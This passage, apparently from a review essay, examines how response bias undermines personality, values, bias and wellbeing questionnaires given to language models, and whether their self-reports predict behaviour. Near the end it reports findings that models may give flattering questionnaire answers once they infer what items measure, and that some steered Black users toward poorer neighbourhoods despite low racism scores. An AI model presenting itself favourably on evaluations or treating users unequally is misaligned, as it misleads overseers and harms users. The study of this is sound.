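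*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects to this whole line of testing. It argues that good fit and measurement invariance are hard to achieve even between human cultures, so their absence is a poor measure of how well a model can simulate a personality. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a missed threshold, but it doesn't justify comparing scores. When invariance fails between two cultures, psychologists have reason to distrust comparisons of their average scores, and the same caution applies to comparing models with people.

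In a newer study, Zierahn and colleagues avoided the problem of simulated respondents by analyzing 244 different models. They also failed to recover the five traits, because four of the traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. A shared tendency to give desirable answers could explain this, since instruction tuning moved base models' scores in that direction.

Such a pull can make even a balanced scale internally consistent, and so can other dimensions that depend on content. Plisiecki and colleagues found that 32 of their 45 questionnaire scores had an absolute correlation above .50 with the dimension that partly reflects how readily a model claims an inner life. For two of those scores, one from a questionnaire on difficulties in regulating emotions and one from a general personality inventory, the absolute correlation was about .93. Items on either questionnaire could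 correlate with one another because of this shared dimension, even if the models had no stable level of the trait in its title.

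## Corrections and alternative instruments

Response bias shifts a questionnaire score up or down, and it also reduces how much the trait affects the answers. Most proposed remedies address the shift, and some do it well. The second problem is harder because if the answers never depended on the trait, no correction can recover it from them.

### Balancing the items

A constant bias cancels out on a balanced scale, and also on an unbalanced one if researchers give the forward-keyed and the recoded reverse-coded averages equal weight. If each answer contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the resulting score is

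$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_F} + \frac{1}{n_R}}$$

where $n_F$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-coded items. With $\sigma$ = 1, the ordinary average of ten items has a standard error of 0.32. Equal weighting raises it to 0.35 with seven forward-keyed items and three reverse-coded ones, which is a small price, but to 0.53 with nine and one. If a questionnaire has no reverse-coded items, like DOSPERT, reweighting can't help.

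If a model ignores the items' content, balancing makes its score less misleading but no more informative. Balancing can reveal a trait that bias has partly hidden, but there was little to reveal in the models Meyer and colleagues tested, whose answers barely correlated on balanced instruments.

### Reversing the scale on half the items

Good opposites of test items are hard to write, and the half-reversal proposed by Meyer and colleagues is appealing because it leaves the items unchanged. They have not tested it. It can cancel a model's preference for certain numbers or positions but not a tendency to agree, so its value depends on which of these biases models have.

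*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It reanalyzes 50 models' answers to 45 questionnaires, which Plisiecki and colleagues had collected for an earlier study. Most of the questionnaires use high numbers for agreement, but some use 1 for "strongly agree". In the raw data, items with nearly the same meaning were at opposite ends of the second main dimension if their scales ran in opposite directions. The direction of a questionnaire's scale correlated at .54 with the average position of its items on that dimension. After the researchers recoded every answer so that higher numbers meant more agreement, the correlation fell to .05.

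If the models had mainly been choosing high numbers, their raw answers should have agreed across the questionnaires, and recoding should have made them disagree. The models seem to have responded to the wording instead, at least on this dimension. This is weaker evidence than a real test of half-reversal would give, because the questionnaires also differed in content and each one worded all its items in the same direction. But half-reversal will miss any bias that also depends on the wording.

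### Screening the answers before scoring them

Clinical psychologists check whether a set of answers is fit to interpret before they look at the scores. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire, has validity scales for this purpose. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, groups such scales by whether they detect inconsistent or fixed answering, exaggerated problems, or downplayed problems. If these scales show that the answers are invalid, the clinician doesn't interpret the rest of the profile.

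The validity scale most relevant to acquiescence is True Response Inconsistency (TRIN), which uses pairs of items with opposite content. In outline, the scorer counts the pairs where a person answered "true" to both items and subtracts the pairs where they answered "false" to both. Someone with eight pairs of the first kind and two of the second scores 6 before standardization. If "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0, each pair contributes the sum of its two answers minus 1, so TRIN is essentially the agree bias index for true-or-false items.

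Cacioli adapted TRIN and five other indices to language models, using data on confidence instead of personality. Twenty models answered 524 test questions. After most answers, they had to choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet that it was correct. The adapted index is

$$\text{TRIN} = \frac{\max(n_{\text{keep}},\, n_{\text{withdraw}})}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

A model's TRIN score ranges from .5, if it keeps half its answers, to 1, if it always makes the same choice. Cacioli acknowledges that this score measures how dominant one response is, whereas the clinical scale measures how inconsistent the responses are. A model that gets 95% of the questions right and withdraws only its wrong answers therefore scores .95, the same as a model that keeps a random 95% of its answers.

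Cacioli's main criteria rely mostly on the correct answers to test questions, which offer a better check than TRIN. A model fails if it keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its correct ones, or withdraws correct answers more often than wrong ones. It also fails if it withdraws at least half of its answers to questions where nearly all models keep theirs.

Four of the 20 models failed the criteria. DeepSeek-R1's decisions to keep an answer correlated at −.80 with whether the answer was correct, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B the correlation was close to zero. Among the 16 models that passed, the correlation averaged .18, which is still weak. Some difference between the groups was to be expected because the criteria use correctness. On about a third of all items, DeepSeek-R1 also withdrew an answer while betting that it was correct, which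 is close to agreeing with a statement and its opposite. No other model did this on more than 0.6% of items.

These thresholds catch only extreme cases. Cacioli's method passes a simulated respondent that keeps a random 80% of its answers, even though this selection is unrelated to whether the answers are correct. The same weakness would affect a personality questionnaire. In the data from Meyer and colleagues, bias still accounted for most of the differences among models after a simple screen removed the five that gave the same answer to every item. If most respondents that pass screening have a moderate bias, their scores still need correcting.

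A clean result on one test may also not carry over to another. Cacioli compared judgments that models made after answering with choices they made before answering, such as whether to ask for a hint, and found inconsistent validity profiles in 12 of the 20 models. Researchers would therefore need to screen each set of answers separately.

### The Pinocchio Inventory

The Pinocchio Inventory of Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues comes closer to the clinical TRIN because it includes pairs of opposite items. It grew out of the dominant dimension in the 45-questionnaire study, which the researchers called the Pinocchio dimension. This dimension partly reflects how readily a model claims an inner life. Scores on it ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, and even closely related models could be far apart. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42.

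In their reanalysis, Plisiecki and colleagues split this dimension into two constructs. Scale A, "gated self-attribution", covers distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power, which developers tend to train assistants to disclaim. One of its items is "I find it hard to relax". Scale B, the "permitted inner life", covers warmth, absorption, inner dialogue and a sense of meaning, with items such as "Even little things can make me happy". They propose that post-training adds the content of B to a model's self-description and selectively suppresses the content of A.

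Acquiescence was a serious problem in the original data, where it correlated at .89 with scores on A. Among the items that measured A without also measuring B, 226 were forward-keyed and only 14 were reverse-coded. The new inventory has 24 items per scale, including some reverse-coded items in each, and six more for checking the answers. Two of the six repeat earlier items, and the other four form two antonym pairs, one contrasting being nervous with being calm and the other liking one's personality with not being proud of oneself. Agreement with both halves of these pairs gives an acquiescence index.

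However, only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-coded, so two-thirds of any constant bias (1 − 2 × 4/24) remains in the score, according to the scoring formula for unbalanced scales. It is therefore unsurprising that raw scores still correlate with yea-saying at about .6.

#### What partialling out acquiescence does

Plisiecki and colleagues deal with the remaining bias statistically. They use the acquiescence index to predict each model's scores on A and B, then correlate what the predictions leave unexplained. This partial correlation is

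$$r_{AB \cdot Y} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AY}\,r_{BY}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AY}^2)(1 - r_{BY}^2)}}$$

where $Y$ is the index. They gave the inventory to 206 open-weight models, of which 183 produced enough valid answers to score. The two scales correlated at .36. If each scale correlates with yea-saying at exactly .6, the numerator is .36 − .6 × .6, and the partial correlation is 0. The reported value was .03. Yea-saying is therefore enough to account for the overlap between the scales, if the index measures it well.

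That is uncertain. Plisiecki and colleagues point out that the index has only four items and that partialling does not remove acquiescence from the scores. A noisy index corrects too little. For example, if the index had a reliability of .7 and its errors were unrelated to the two scales, a full correction would give a partial correlation of about −.32 instead of 0. The index probably contains some noise, since models' answers to the two repeated items correlated with their original answers at only .25 and .49 in this sample.

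Partialling out the index may also remove some of what the inventory is supposed to measure, namely a model's willingness to claim experiences. A model that denies having feelings might reject both "nervous" and "calm", which the index would count as nay-saying, and the same denial would lower its scores on A and B.

#### Results that survived the correction

Models with higher A tended to show a smaller increase in agreement with A items when simulating a person rather than answering as themselves. This result survived the correction, with the correlation changing from −.67 to −.62. But part of the correlation arises because the increase is calculated by subtracting the model's own answers to A items.

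The relationship between A and model size doesn't have this problem. Larger post-trained models scored lower on A (r = −.42), while size made little difference among base models (r = .11). On a scale from 0 to 1, A fell by about 0.10 for each tenfold increase in size. Controlling for acquiescence and refusals reduced the drop to about 0.06, which was still statistically significant. Plisiecki and colleagues noticed this pattern only during the analysis, so it needs testing on new models.

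They also compared 67 base models with their own post-trained versions. Scores on B rose by 0.20 on average and increased in 62 of the pairs, whereas scores on A rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. Because the two scales have the same mix of forward-keyed and reverse-coded items, a constant increase in yea-saying would raise both equally, so it can't explain the 0.16 difference between the two increases.

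Yea-saying could still explain part of the rise in B. For example, it might have raised both scales by 0.12 while post-training raised B by a further 0.08 and lowered A by 0.08. Because the researchers restricted base models to valid numbers but let most post-trained models answer freely in a chat format, they also can't separate the effect of training from that of format.

An earlier round with 41 models gives better evidence that the scales measure something besides yea-saying. Each model answered three versions of the inventory that had no sentences in common. Scores on the same scale correlated at .84 across versions, while scores on different scales correlated at .27. Yea-saying should raise both figures by similar amounts, so most of the gap probably comes from stable differences in how models respond to the content.

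### Forced choice

Forced choice prevents a model from agreeing with every statement. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, tried it on six models with the 120 statements of a Big Five questionnaire. They grouped the statements into blocks of three. The statements in a block were about different traits and had desirability ratings within two points of one another on a ten-point scale. The model ranked the three statements by how well they described its nature as an AI. The researchers presented every block in all six orders and built five versions of the test with different groupings. For comparison, the models also rated each statement separately on a seven-point scale.

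Li and colleagues report a consistency index for each format. For ratings, the index is 1 minus one-seventh of the average gap between a trait's forward-keyed and recoded reverse-coded scores, so readers can calculate the gap from the index.

| Model | Consistency of ratings | Implied gap in points | Consistency of forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .33 | 4.7 | .82 |
| GLM-4-9B | .85 | 1.0 | .78 |
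| GPT-3.5 | .78 | 1.6 | .86 |
| GPT-4o | .73 | 1.9 | .92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .67 | 2.3 | .90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .70 | 2.1 | .93 |

The largest possible gap is 6 points, so Llama's answers hardly depended on the direction of the item. The other gaps are harder to interpret because they have no sign and so don't distinguish agreement from disagreement. Some may also reflect differences in how extreme the items are, as with "insult people".

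The consistency indices for forced choice and ratings measure different things, so they can't show which format is more consistent, even though forced choice looks much more consistent for five of the six models. GLM-4-9B has the best score on one index and the worst on the other. For each pair of statements in a block, the forced-choice index takes the share of the six presentations in which the model ranked them in its more common order, so it can't fall below .5. A model that always ranks the statements by their position on the page scores exactly .5, and one that ranks them at random scores about .66 on average. The observed values of .78 to .93 therefore show that the rankings depended on the statements.

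#### Scores that only rank traits within a respondent

Forced choice has its own drawback, because its scores can hide differences in overall trait levels. A forward-keyed statement scores 1 if the model ranks it first, 0 if second and −1 if third, and a reverse-coded statement scores the opposite. The scores for a block of three forward-keyed statements therefore always add up to zero. Suppose one model would rate such statements about conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion 7, 6 and 5, and another would rate them 3, 2 and 1. Both models rank the statements in the same order and get the same scores, although the ratings suggest very different levels of all three traits.

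Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which traits are stronger or weaker within one respondent, but they can't show that one model is more conscientious than another.

The blocks used by Li and colleagues include reverse-coded statements, which could in principle loosen this constraint. Matching the statements on desirability largely restores it. Desirable statements tend to be forward-keyed for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and reverse-coded for neuroticism. If every block contained only desirable statements or only undesirable ones, the scores would always satisfy

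$$O + C + E + A - N = 0$$

where each letter stands for a trait. A model with high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism would then need a negative total for openness and extraversion. Li and colleagues found much lower extraversion with forced choice than with ratings, and suggest that the lower scores are truer to the models because models have no real social needs. That may be right, but the scoring would push extraversion down in any case.

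Okada and colleagues avoid simple point totals for this reason. Their item response model estimates every respondent's traits on a common scale, although their closely matched pairs contain little information about absolute levels. A mismatched pair such as "I work hard" and "I lose my temper" would contain more, but a respondent who wants to make a good impression will know which statement to pick.

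#### Does the format change the conclusions?

Changing the response format sometimes makes little difference. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and choose among three ways of handling emotions, then repeated the test with separate ratings of each strategy from 1 to 5. The paper reports largely the same links between the characters' traits and their strategies in both formats, including a tendency for more conscientious characters to express less genuine emotion. However, because GPT-5.4 played every character, a constant bias in its ratings would shift them all equally and leave these correlations unchanged. The agreement between formats is therefore weak evidence about comparisons between models.

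*GYROval* cites a warning from survey research that forced choice may replace one response effect with another. For example, a model may favor the first statement in a block, although presenting every order, as Li and colleagues did, removes a constant preference of this kind from the average. *GYROval* also notes that studies of language models disagree about whether restricting the options strengthens or weakens the results.

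### Asking other models

Researchers can also avoid self-description by having observers rate the model. Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, used language model agents as observers and found that the agents' ratings agreed more closely with human judgments than self-reports did. Combining ratings from several observers improved the results further, with gains up to about five to seven observers.

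The observers may have response biases too. Averaging their ratings reduces biases that differ between observers, but not a bias they all share. If the observers run on the same model, they may share most of their tendency to give high or low ratings.

### Splitting up millions of word ratings

The word-rating study by Kriegmair and Wulff replaces the questionnaire with a much larger task. Each of the ten models rated the words five times on each of 14 qualities, producing about 74.9 million ratings. The design is crossed, meaning that every model rates every word in the set for a given quality. This makes it possible to split each rating into parts:

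$$y_{ijk} = \mu + \tau_i + \beta_j + \iota_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $y_{ijk}$ is the $k$th rating of word $i$ by model $j$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. Consensus, $\tau_i$, is how far the models collectively rate word $i$ above or below that average. Bias, $\beta_j$, is how far model $j$'s ratings are generally above or below the other models'. Idiosyncrasy, $\iota_{ij}$, is the deviation specific to model $j$'s ratings of word $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is noise.

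To illustrate the calculation, suppose two models rate how exciting two words are on a scale from 1 to 9, with each rating averaged over enough repetitions to make the noise negligible.

| Model | "Funeral" | "Storm" | Model's average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 3 | 7 | 5 | −1 |
| Second model | 6 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Average for the word | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6 | |
| Consensus | −1.5 | +1.5 | | |

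The first model should rate "funeral" 6 − 1.5 − 1 = 3.5 based on consensus and bias alone. It gives a 3, so its idiosyncrasy for that word is −0.5. With a single rating, that half-point could be random variation. The five repetitions let Kriegmair and Wulff estimate how much of the variation is noise.

Across the 14 qualities, consensus accounted for an average of 32.1% of the variance, idiosyncrasy for 16.9%, and bias and noise together for the remaining 51%. Idiosyncrasy ranged from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with men or women. As a check, the researchers simulated data with no idiosyncrasy, and the method's estimate of it never exceeded 0.033% of the variance.

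The method removes a constant lean without reverse-coded items, because ratings of thousands of different words show where a model's ratings generally fall. It does not remove other response styles. In the example, the first model's ratings are 4 points apart and the second's are 2. The half-point deviations could mean only that the first model uses more of the scale, but the equation has no term for this, so the method treats them as idiosyncrasy.

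The coherence of each model's deviations suggests that differences in scale use do not fully explain them. A model's deviations on 13 qualities explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much of the variance in its deviations on the remaining quality as other models' deviations did. If models differed only in how widely they spread their ratings, all their deviations would follow the same consensus, and another model's deviations should predict a model's deviations about as well as its own do.

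A trait would also appear in the idiosyncrasy term if researchers applied this method to a questionnaire. After allowing for its general lean, an extraverted model would rate "I like parties" higher than expected and "I am quiet" lower. The word ratings show that models can have stable, individual patterns of this kind even when their average ratings are biased, but not that any of these patterns corresponds to extraversion or another familiar trait.

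## Does response bias make self-report unsuitable for language models?

The argument against self-report starts from three premises:

1. A score measures a trait only if it depends on what the items say.
2. Language models' scores differ mostly because of a preference that has nothing to do with the items' content.
3. Common instruments do not separate this preference from the trait.

If all three premises are true, the scores do not measure the trait, though a better scoring method might still make the questionnaires usable. A stronger version of the argument rules that out by adding a fourth premise, that nothing useful remains once researchers remove the preference.

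### How much a biased score depends on the trait

The first premise is hard to dispute. Agreeing with everything may be informative in its own right, as Couch and Keniston thought, but a questionnaire that picks up only this habit measures yea-saying and not extraversion. Dependence on content is a matter of degree, though, and the measurement model shows how much of it survives. An ordinary score equals $\theta + (1-2p)b$, where $p$ is the share of reverse-coded items. If trait and bias are independent and noise is negligible, scores and traits correlate across models at

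$$r = \frac{\sigma_\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

The table assumes a bias share of 85%, in the middle of the range that Meyer and colleagues found for personality.

| Reverse-coded items | Correlation between score and trait |
|---|---|
| None | .39 |
| 3 in 10 | .72 |
| 4 in 10 | .90 |
| Half | 1.00 |

So the argument depends heavily on the third premise. A bias of this size would make the score a poor measure of the trait on an instrument with no reverse-coded items, such as DOSPERT, but it would have little effect on how models rank on the nearly balanced IPIP-NEO-300.

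Noise is a further problem because the models' trait estimates differ so little. If the biases that Meyer's team reports are in scale points, the trait estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.16 points. Suppose each answer typically differs by 1 point from the value predicted from trait and bias, for reasons specific to the item. The average of 60 answers is then typically off by $1/\sqrt{60}$, or 0.13 points, which is nearly as large as the standard deviation. A balanced scale can therefore remove the bias and still rank the models badly.

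### Shared traits, better models and other subjects

A high bias share does not rule out strong traits that all models share, which are plausible because developers train their assistants toward similar goals. However, helpful and careful models should have trait estimates well above the midpoint on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and the estimates of Meyer and colleagues stay close to it.

But most of those estimates come from open-weight models, many of them small. GPT-5 scored high on conscientiousness in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, so the most capable models may share a profile that doesn't show in results for the larger group. The most capable models are also less biased, and ten proprietary models are too few to estimate their bias share reliably. The second premise is therefore well supported for open-weight models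 answering personality questions, but much less so for the models most people use.

Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then repeated them with the answer options in the opposite order. Each number stayed with its label, so a model that responds to the content should have given the same answers. Most models changed many of their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B repeated only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B repeated 28% on the racism one.

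Rewording the items had less effect. For most models, the share of unchanged answers was within the range seen among 150 Americans who answered both versions. Position therefore matters on these subjects too, but the test doesn't show how much of the difference between models position explains.

The second premise may not hold for items about things assistants do. Contreras built a questionnaire from such items, and 25 models' scores from one half of the runs correlated at .965 or higher with their scores from the other half. A stable bias could also produce stable scores, but that is unlikely on the three scales that kept enough forward-keyed and reverse-coded items to compare, because the gaps between the two kinds of item were small.

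### Treating one model as a population

In a well-known defense of personality testing, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Serapio-García and colleagues put many persona descriptions into the prompt and treated the answers as a sample of respondents, instead of counting each model as one respondent. According to Contreras, the study covered 18 models, two Big Five questionnaires and more than half a million answers. For the largest instruction-tuned models, different measures of the same trait gave similar results, with convergent correlations of about .80 to .90. Prompts designed to change a trait also changed the text that the models wrote. Jung and colleagues report that reliability and validity were high for 8 of the 18 models.

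These results are compatible with a strong response bias. For example, two models could portray the same three characters equally well on an all-forward scale even if one had a bias of +0.8 and the other a bias of −0.3.

| Character | Intended trait level | Model with bias +0.8 | Model with bias −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Average | 3 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Outgoing | 4 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

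Within each model, the scores correlate perfectly with the intended levels, because a constant bias does not change a correlation. But the first model rates its average character higher than the second rates its outgoing one. High validity across personas shows that a model can work out how a described person would answer, but not that two models' scores are comparable or that a model without a persona has a trait of its own.

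Jung and colleagues raise a related objection, that the results may depend on which personas the researchers choose. If the personas are very different, any questionnaire will look reliable, because the differences between them are much larger than the noise.

### Personas based on real employees

A harder test is whether personas answer like the people they describe. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to 68 items about organizational change, work engagement and job performance. They gave 37 models profiles of 100 of these employees, each containing 11 facts such as age, education and managerial role, and asked each model to answer all 68 items as that person.

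A respondent's acquiescence index is the average of their raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-coded items on the two instruments that have both kinds. The table shows how far some of the models were from the human average on this index, in human standard deviations. The other columns give the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers at the ends and at the midpoint of the scale.

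| Model | Acquiescence | Answers at the ends | Answers at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | +1.26 | −26 | +29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.89 | −23 | +10 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.69 | −24 | +17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.09 | −23 | +13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.36 | −27 | +27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.54 | −26 | +23 |
| Average of 37 models | +0.24 | −22 | +17 |

Twenty-nine of the 37 models acquiesced more than the employees did, but most only slightly. If the employees varied as much as the Brazilian students, whose index had a standard deviation of 0.37 points, the average difference would be about 0.09 points and the largest about 0.47. All six Claude models fell below the employees' average and all five OpenAI models were above it, so the developer may matter. A negative value means that a model agreed less than the employees did, not necessarily that it was nay-saying.

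Raw answers to forward-keyed and reverse-coded items also correlated negatively in all 31 models that the researchers checked. People show the same pattern, but the models that Meyer and colleagues tested without personas show the opposite. A persona may help because it gives the model facts to answer from. However, the models also saw all 68 items at once, and the questions were about work instead of personality, so the persona may not explain the whole difference.

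The models' answers were unrealistic despite their low acquiescence. The models gave few strong answers, and a typical simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points across items, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. The models also distinguished less between related qualities than people did. By a common statistical criterion, 67% of the pairs of related subscales were too strongly correlated to count as separate qualities, compared with 33% in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model forms one overall impression of the persona, such as "hardworking", and bases all its answers on it.

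The researchers combined five kinds of similarity to the human data into a score from 0 to 1. The best model scored .81. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that imitates the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored .82 after the researchers fitted it to the answers of the other 163 employees. The real answers of the 100 employees scored .89. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the language models were given no human answers to the questionnaire, but it does show that realistic correlations between answers are no evidence of understanding the people described.

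The researchers also used each model's simulated employees to predict job performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested the predictions on real employees. Predictions based on other real employees explained 28% of the variance. Those based on simulated employees had an average $R^2$ of −.14, which is worse than guessing the mean for everyone, although four models matched the human result. $R^2$ also penalizes predictions that are consistently too high or too low, so some models may have ranked the employees reasonably well and still scored poorly.

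Repeated runs of the same persona gave similar scores, with a median reliability of .87, compared with a published figure of .78 for humans. So Serapio-García and colleagues can be right that persona-based scores are reliable and agree across questionnaires, even though the simulated people are poor substitutes for real ones.

### Do self-reports predict behavior?

The strongest premise, that nothing useful remains once response bias is separated out, needs a test outside the questionnaire. Contreras provides one for the items about assistants. The 25 models each answered 20 ordinary requests five times, for 2,500 responses in all. The requests gave the models a chance to show behavior such as caution or long-windedness without requiring it. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three language models rated all 2,500.

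The table gives correlations across the 25 models. Responsiveness means adapting to the user, deference means staying within the request and withholding judgment, and guardedness means caution and refusal. The last column shows how closely different halves of the human ratings agreed on the order of the models.

| Scale | Self-report and human ratings | Judges and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
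|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 |
| Average | .09 | .51 | |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

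Unreliable ratings limit how high these correlations can go. Even a perfect self-report can't be expected to correlate with the ratings more strongly than the square root of their reliability. This limit is .56 for verbosity and .79 for guardedness. Verbosity's correlation of .40 is therefore 71% of the expected maximum, but unreliable ratings don't explain guardedness's correlation of −.14.

With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about .40 to be significant at the 5% level, so the result for any one scale is uncertain. The interval for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70. The low average is more convincing than any of the five individual results, but one or two of the scales could still be useful.

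Verbosity is also a partial exception in another sense, because models that called themselves wordy did not write many more words (r = .12). Self-reported verbosity seems instead to track whether people find a model's elaboration unnecessary. The scale is also one of the two with few reverse-coded items, so yea-saying may have contributed to its scores.

Response bias probably isn't the main reason for the poor result elsewhere, because the scales with the best balance did no better. The rating format may be the cause instead. Contreras also wrote multiple-choice scenarios for the same behaviors, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items, with an average correlation of −.07. If two forms of self-report give such different rankings, at least one of them must be a poor guide to behavior.

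A correlation of .09 is low given that Contreras's raters judged the same behavior that the models had described, which should have produced much higher correlations. The Brazilian students' corrected personality scores correlated at only .15 to .17 with their test results, and psychologists still find such scores useful, but a mathematics test doesn't measure conscientiousness directly.

Using language models as judges can hide the problem. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with the language model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. Someone who used only model judges would have concluded that the scale was valid. The difference between the correlations was just significant (p = .04) without a correction for multiple tests, so it is a reason for caution but not an established effect. The same caution applies to Huang and Hadfi's proposal to replace self-reports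 with ratings from other models, although their observer models agreed with people better than the self-reports did.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their behavior on more sensitive subjects. In the sexism test, models wrote reference letters for men and women. In the racism test, they recommended neighborhoods in ten American cities to people who differed only in race, and in the morality test, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

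Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores had higher racism scores (.47), those that valued authority scored higher on benevolent sexism (.43), and those that valued fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37). These correlations support self-report less than they appear to, because a tendency to agree with items can make two scales correlate positively if agreeing raises the score on both. That tendency can't easily explain the negative correlation, but the negative correlation is the weakest of the three.

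The scores did not predict behavior. Correlations with the matching tasks were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave worse. Within several model families, larger models scored lower on the racism questionnaire but steered Black users more strongly towards poorer neighborhoods. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

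The racism result is more convincing than the sexism result because the measure of sexist letters has a flaw. It counts words from lists of stereotypes, and the list of stereotypically female ("communal") words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Since "her" is the counterpart of both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman counts as more communal than an otherwise identical letter about a man. How sexist a model appears therefore depends partly on how often it uses pronouns. All the behavior comparisons are also limited to 16 models, several from the same families.

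*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* measures models' values and personality traits without grading free text. It takes 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five prewritten responses, and uses the judgments of 681 people to link the responses to values and traits. It then calculates how probable each response is for eight open-weight models. A model that gives high probability to responses linked with benevolence ranks high on benevolence, regardless of its self-report answers.

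Within a model, two questionnaires on the same values produced similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of .74. For two Big Five questionnaires, the average was .77. Correlations between the questionnaires and the response probabilities were much lower, at .28 to .31 for values and .11 to .26 for personality. The personality correlations are crude because there are only five traits to rank, and they ranged from −.80 to .90 for individual models.

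A constant bias toward higher or lower ratings can't explain the disagreement about values. The values questionnaires have no reverse-coded items, so such a bias shifts all ten values by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The researchers also averaged over both orders of the answer scale, which cancels a preference for one position. People's questionnaire scores predicted which of the prewritten responses they identified with, so the two methods measure related things.

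Another explanation in the study is that a model can tell from the wording of questionnaire items what they measure, and use this to give consistent, flattering answers. When the researchers rewrote the items to make what they measured less obvious, the answers became less consistent. The original argument therefore has a gap, because answers can depend on what an item says without depending on the model's own trait. Passing the test in the first premise is necessary for a valid score but not enough.

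The same study found that telling a model to answer as a member of some demographic group shifted its questionnaire scores in realistic ways but not its response probabilities. Serapio-García and colleagues did find changes in generated text, but their prompts were designed to change a trait. A prompt to act as an extravert specifies what kind of text to write, whereas the model has to infer much more from an age and a gender.

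### Wellbeing questionnaires

Personality tests have no correct answers, but observers can rate whether a model is cautious or wordy. A wellbeing score is much harder to check, so Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, looked for consistency. They adapted the Ryff scale, a 42-item questionnaire on six aspects of psychological wellbeing such as autonomy, purpose in life and self-acceptance, and replaced items that assumed a body, colleagues or a family.

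Most of the models the researchers first tried refused to answer, some of them 80% to 100% of the time, so the study covers four that cooperated. Each model answered every item in a separate conversation, and the researchers repeated the questionnaire 20 times for each version of the prompt. The versions differed in ways that should not have affected the answers. One asked for the answer in a code block, one for a mathematical symbol after each sentence, and one for a flower emoji after each word. Another began with an unrelated dialogue between two anxious friends, and the last told the model that it disliked cats.

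Total scores can run from 42 to 294, with a midpoint of 168.

| Model | Original prompt | Highest average with a changed prompt | Difference per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 70B | 160.7 | 182.9 (flowers) | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 177.7 | 204.0 (code block) | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170.3 | 202.2 (dialogue) | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 210.0 | 253.1 (dialogue) | 1.0 |

A full point per item on a seven-point scale is a large change for a trait that is supposed to be stable. Acquiescence doesn't explain the change, because the scale is balanced and a constant shift towards agreement would have canceled out. Giving the same answer to every item can't explain Sonnet 3.7's total after the dialogue either, since that would give exactly 168. The model's answers must have depended on the items' content, but the score still didn't measure a stable level of wellbeing.

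Tagliabue and Dung found that the answers were coherent within each version of the prompt but changed between versions, which they compared to a radio jumping between stations. Their test of coherence was lenient, requiring only that the answers on at least four of the six subscales have a standard deviation below 2. A model that answered 3 to every item would have passed, because recoding turns its answers into a mix of 3s and 5s with a standard deviation of about 1. Consistently passing this test therefore rules out random answering but not a mild tendency to agree with everything.

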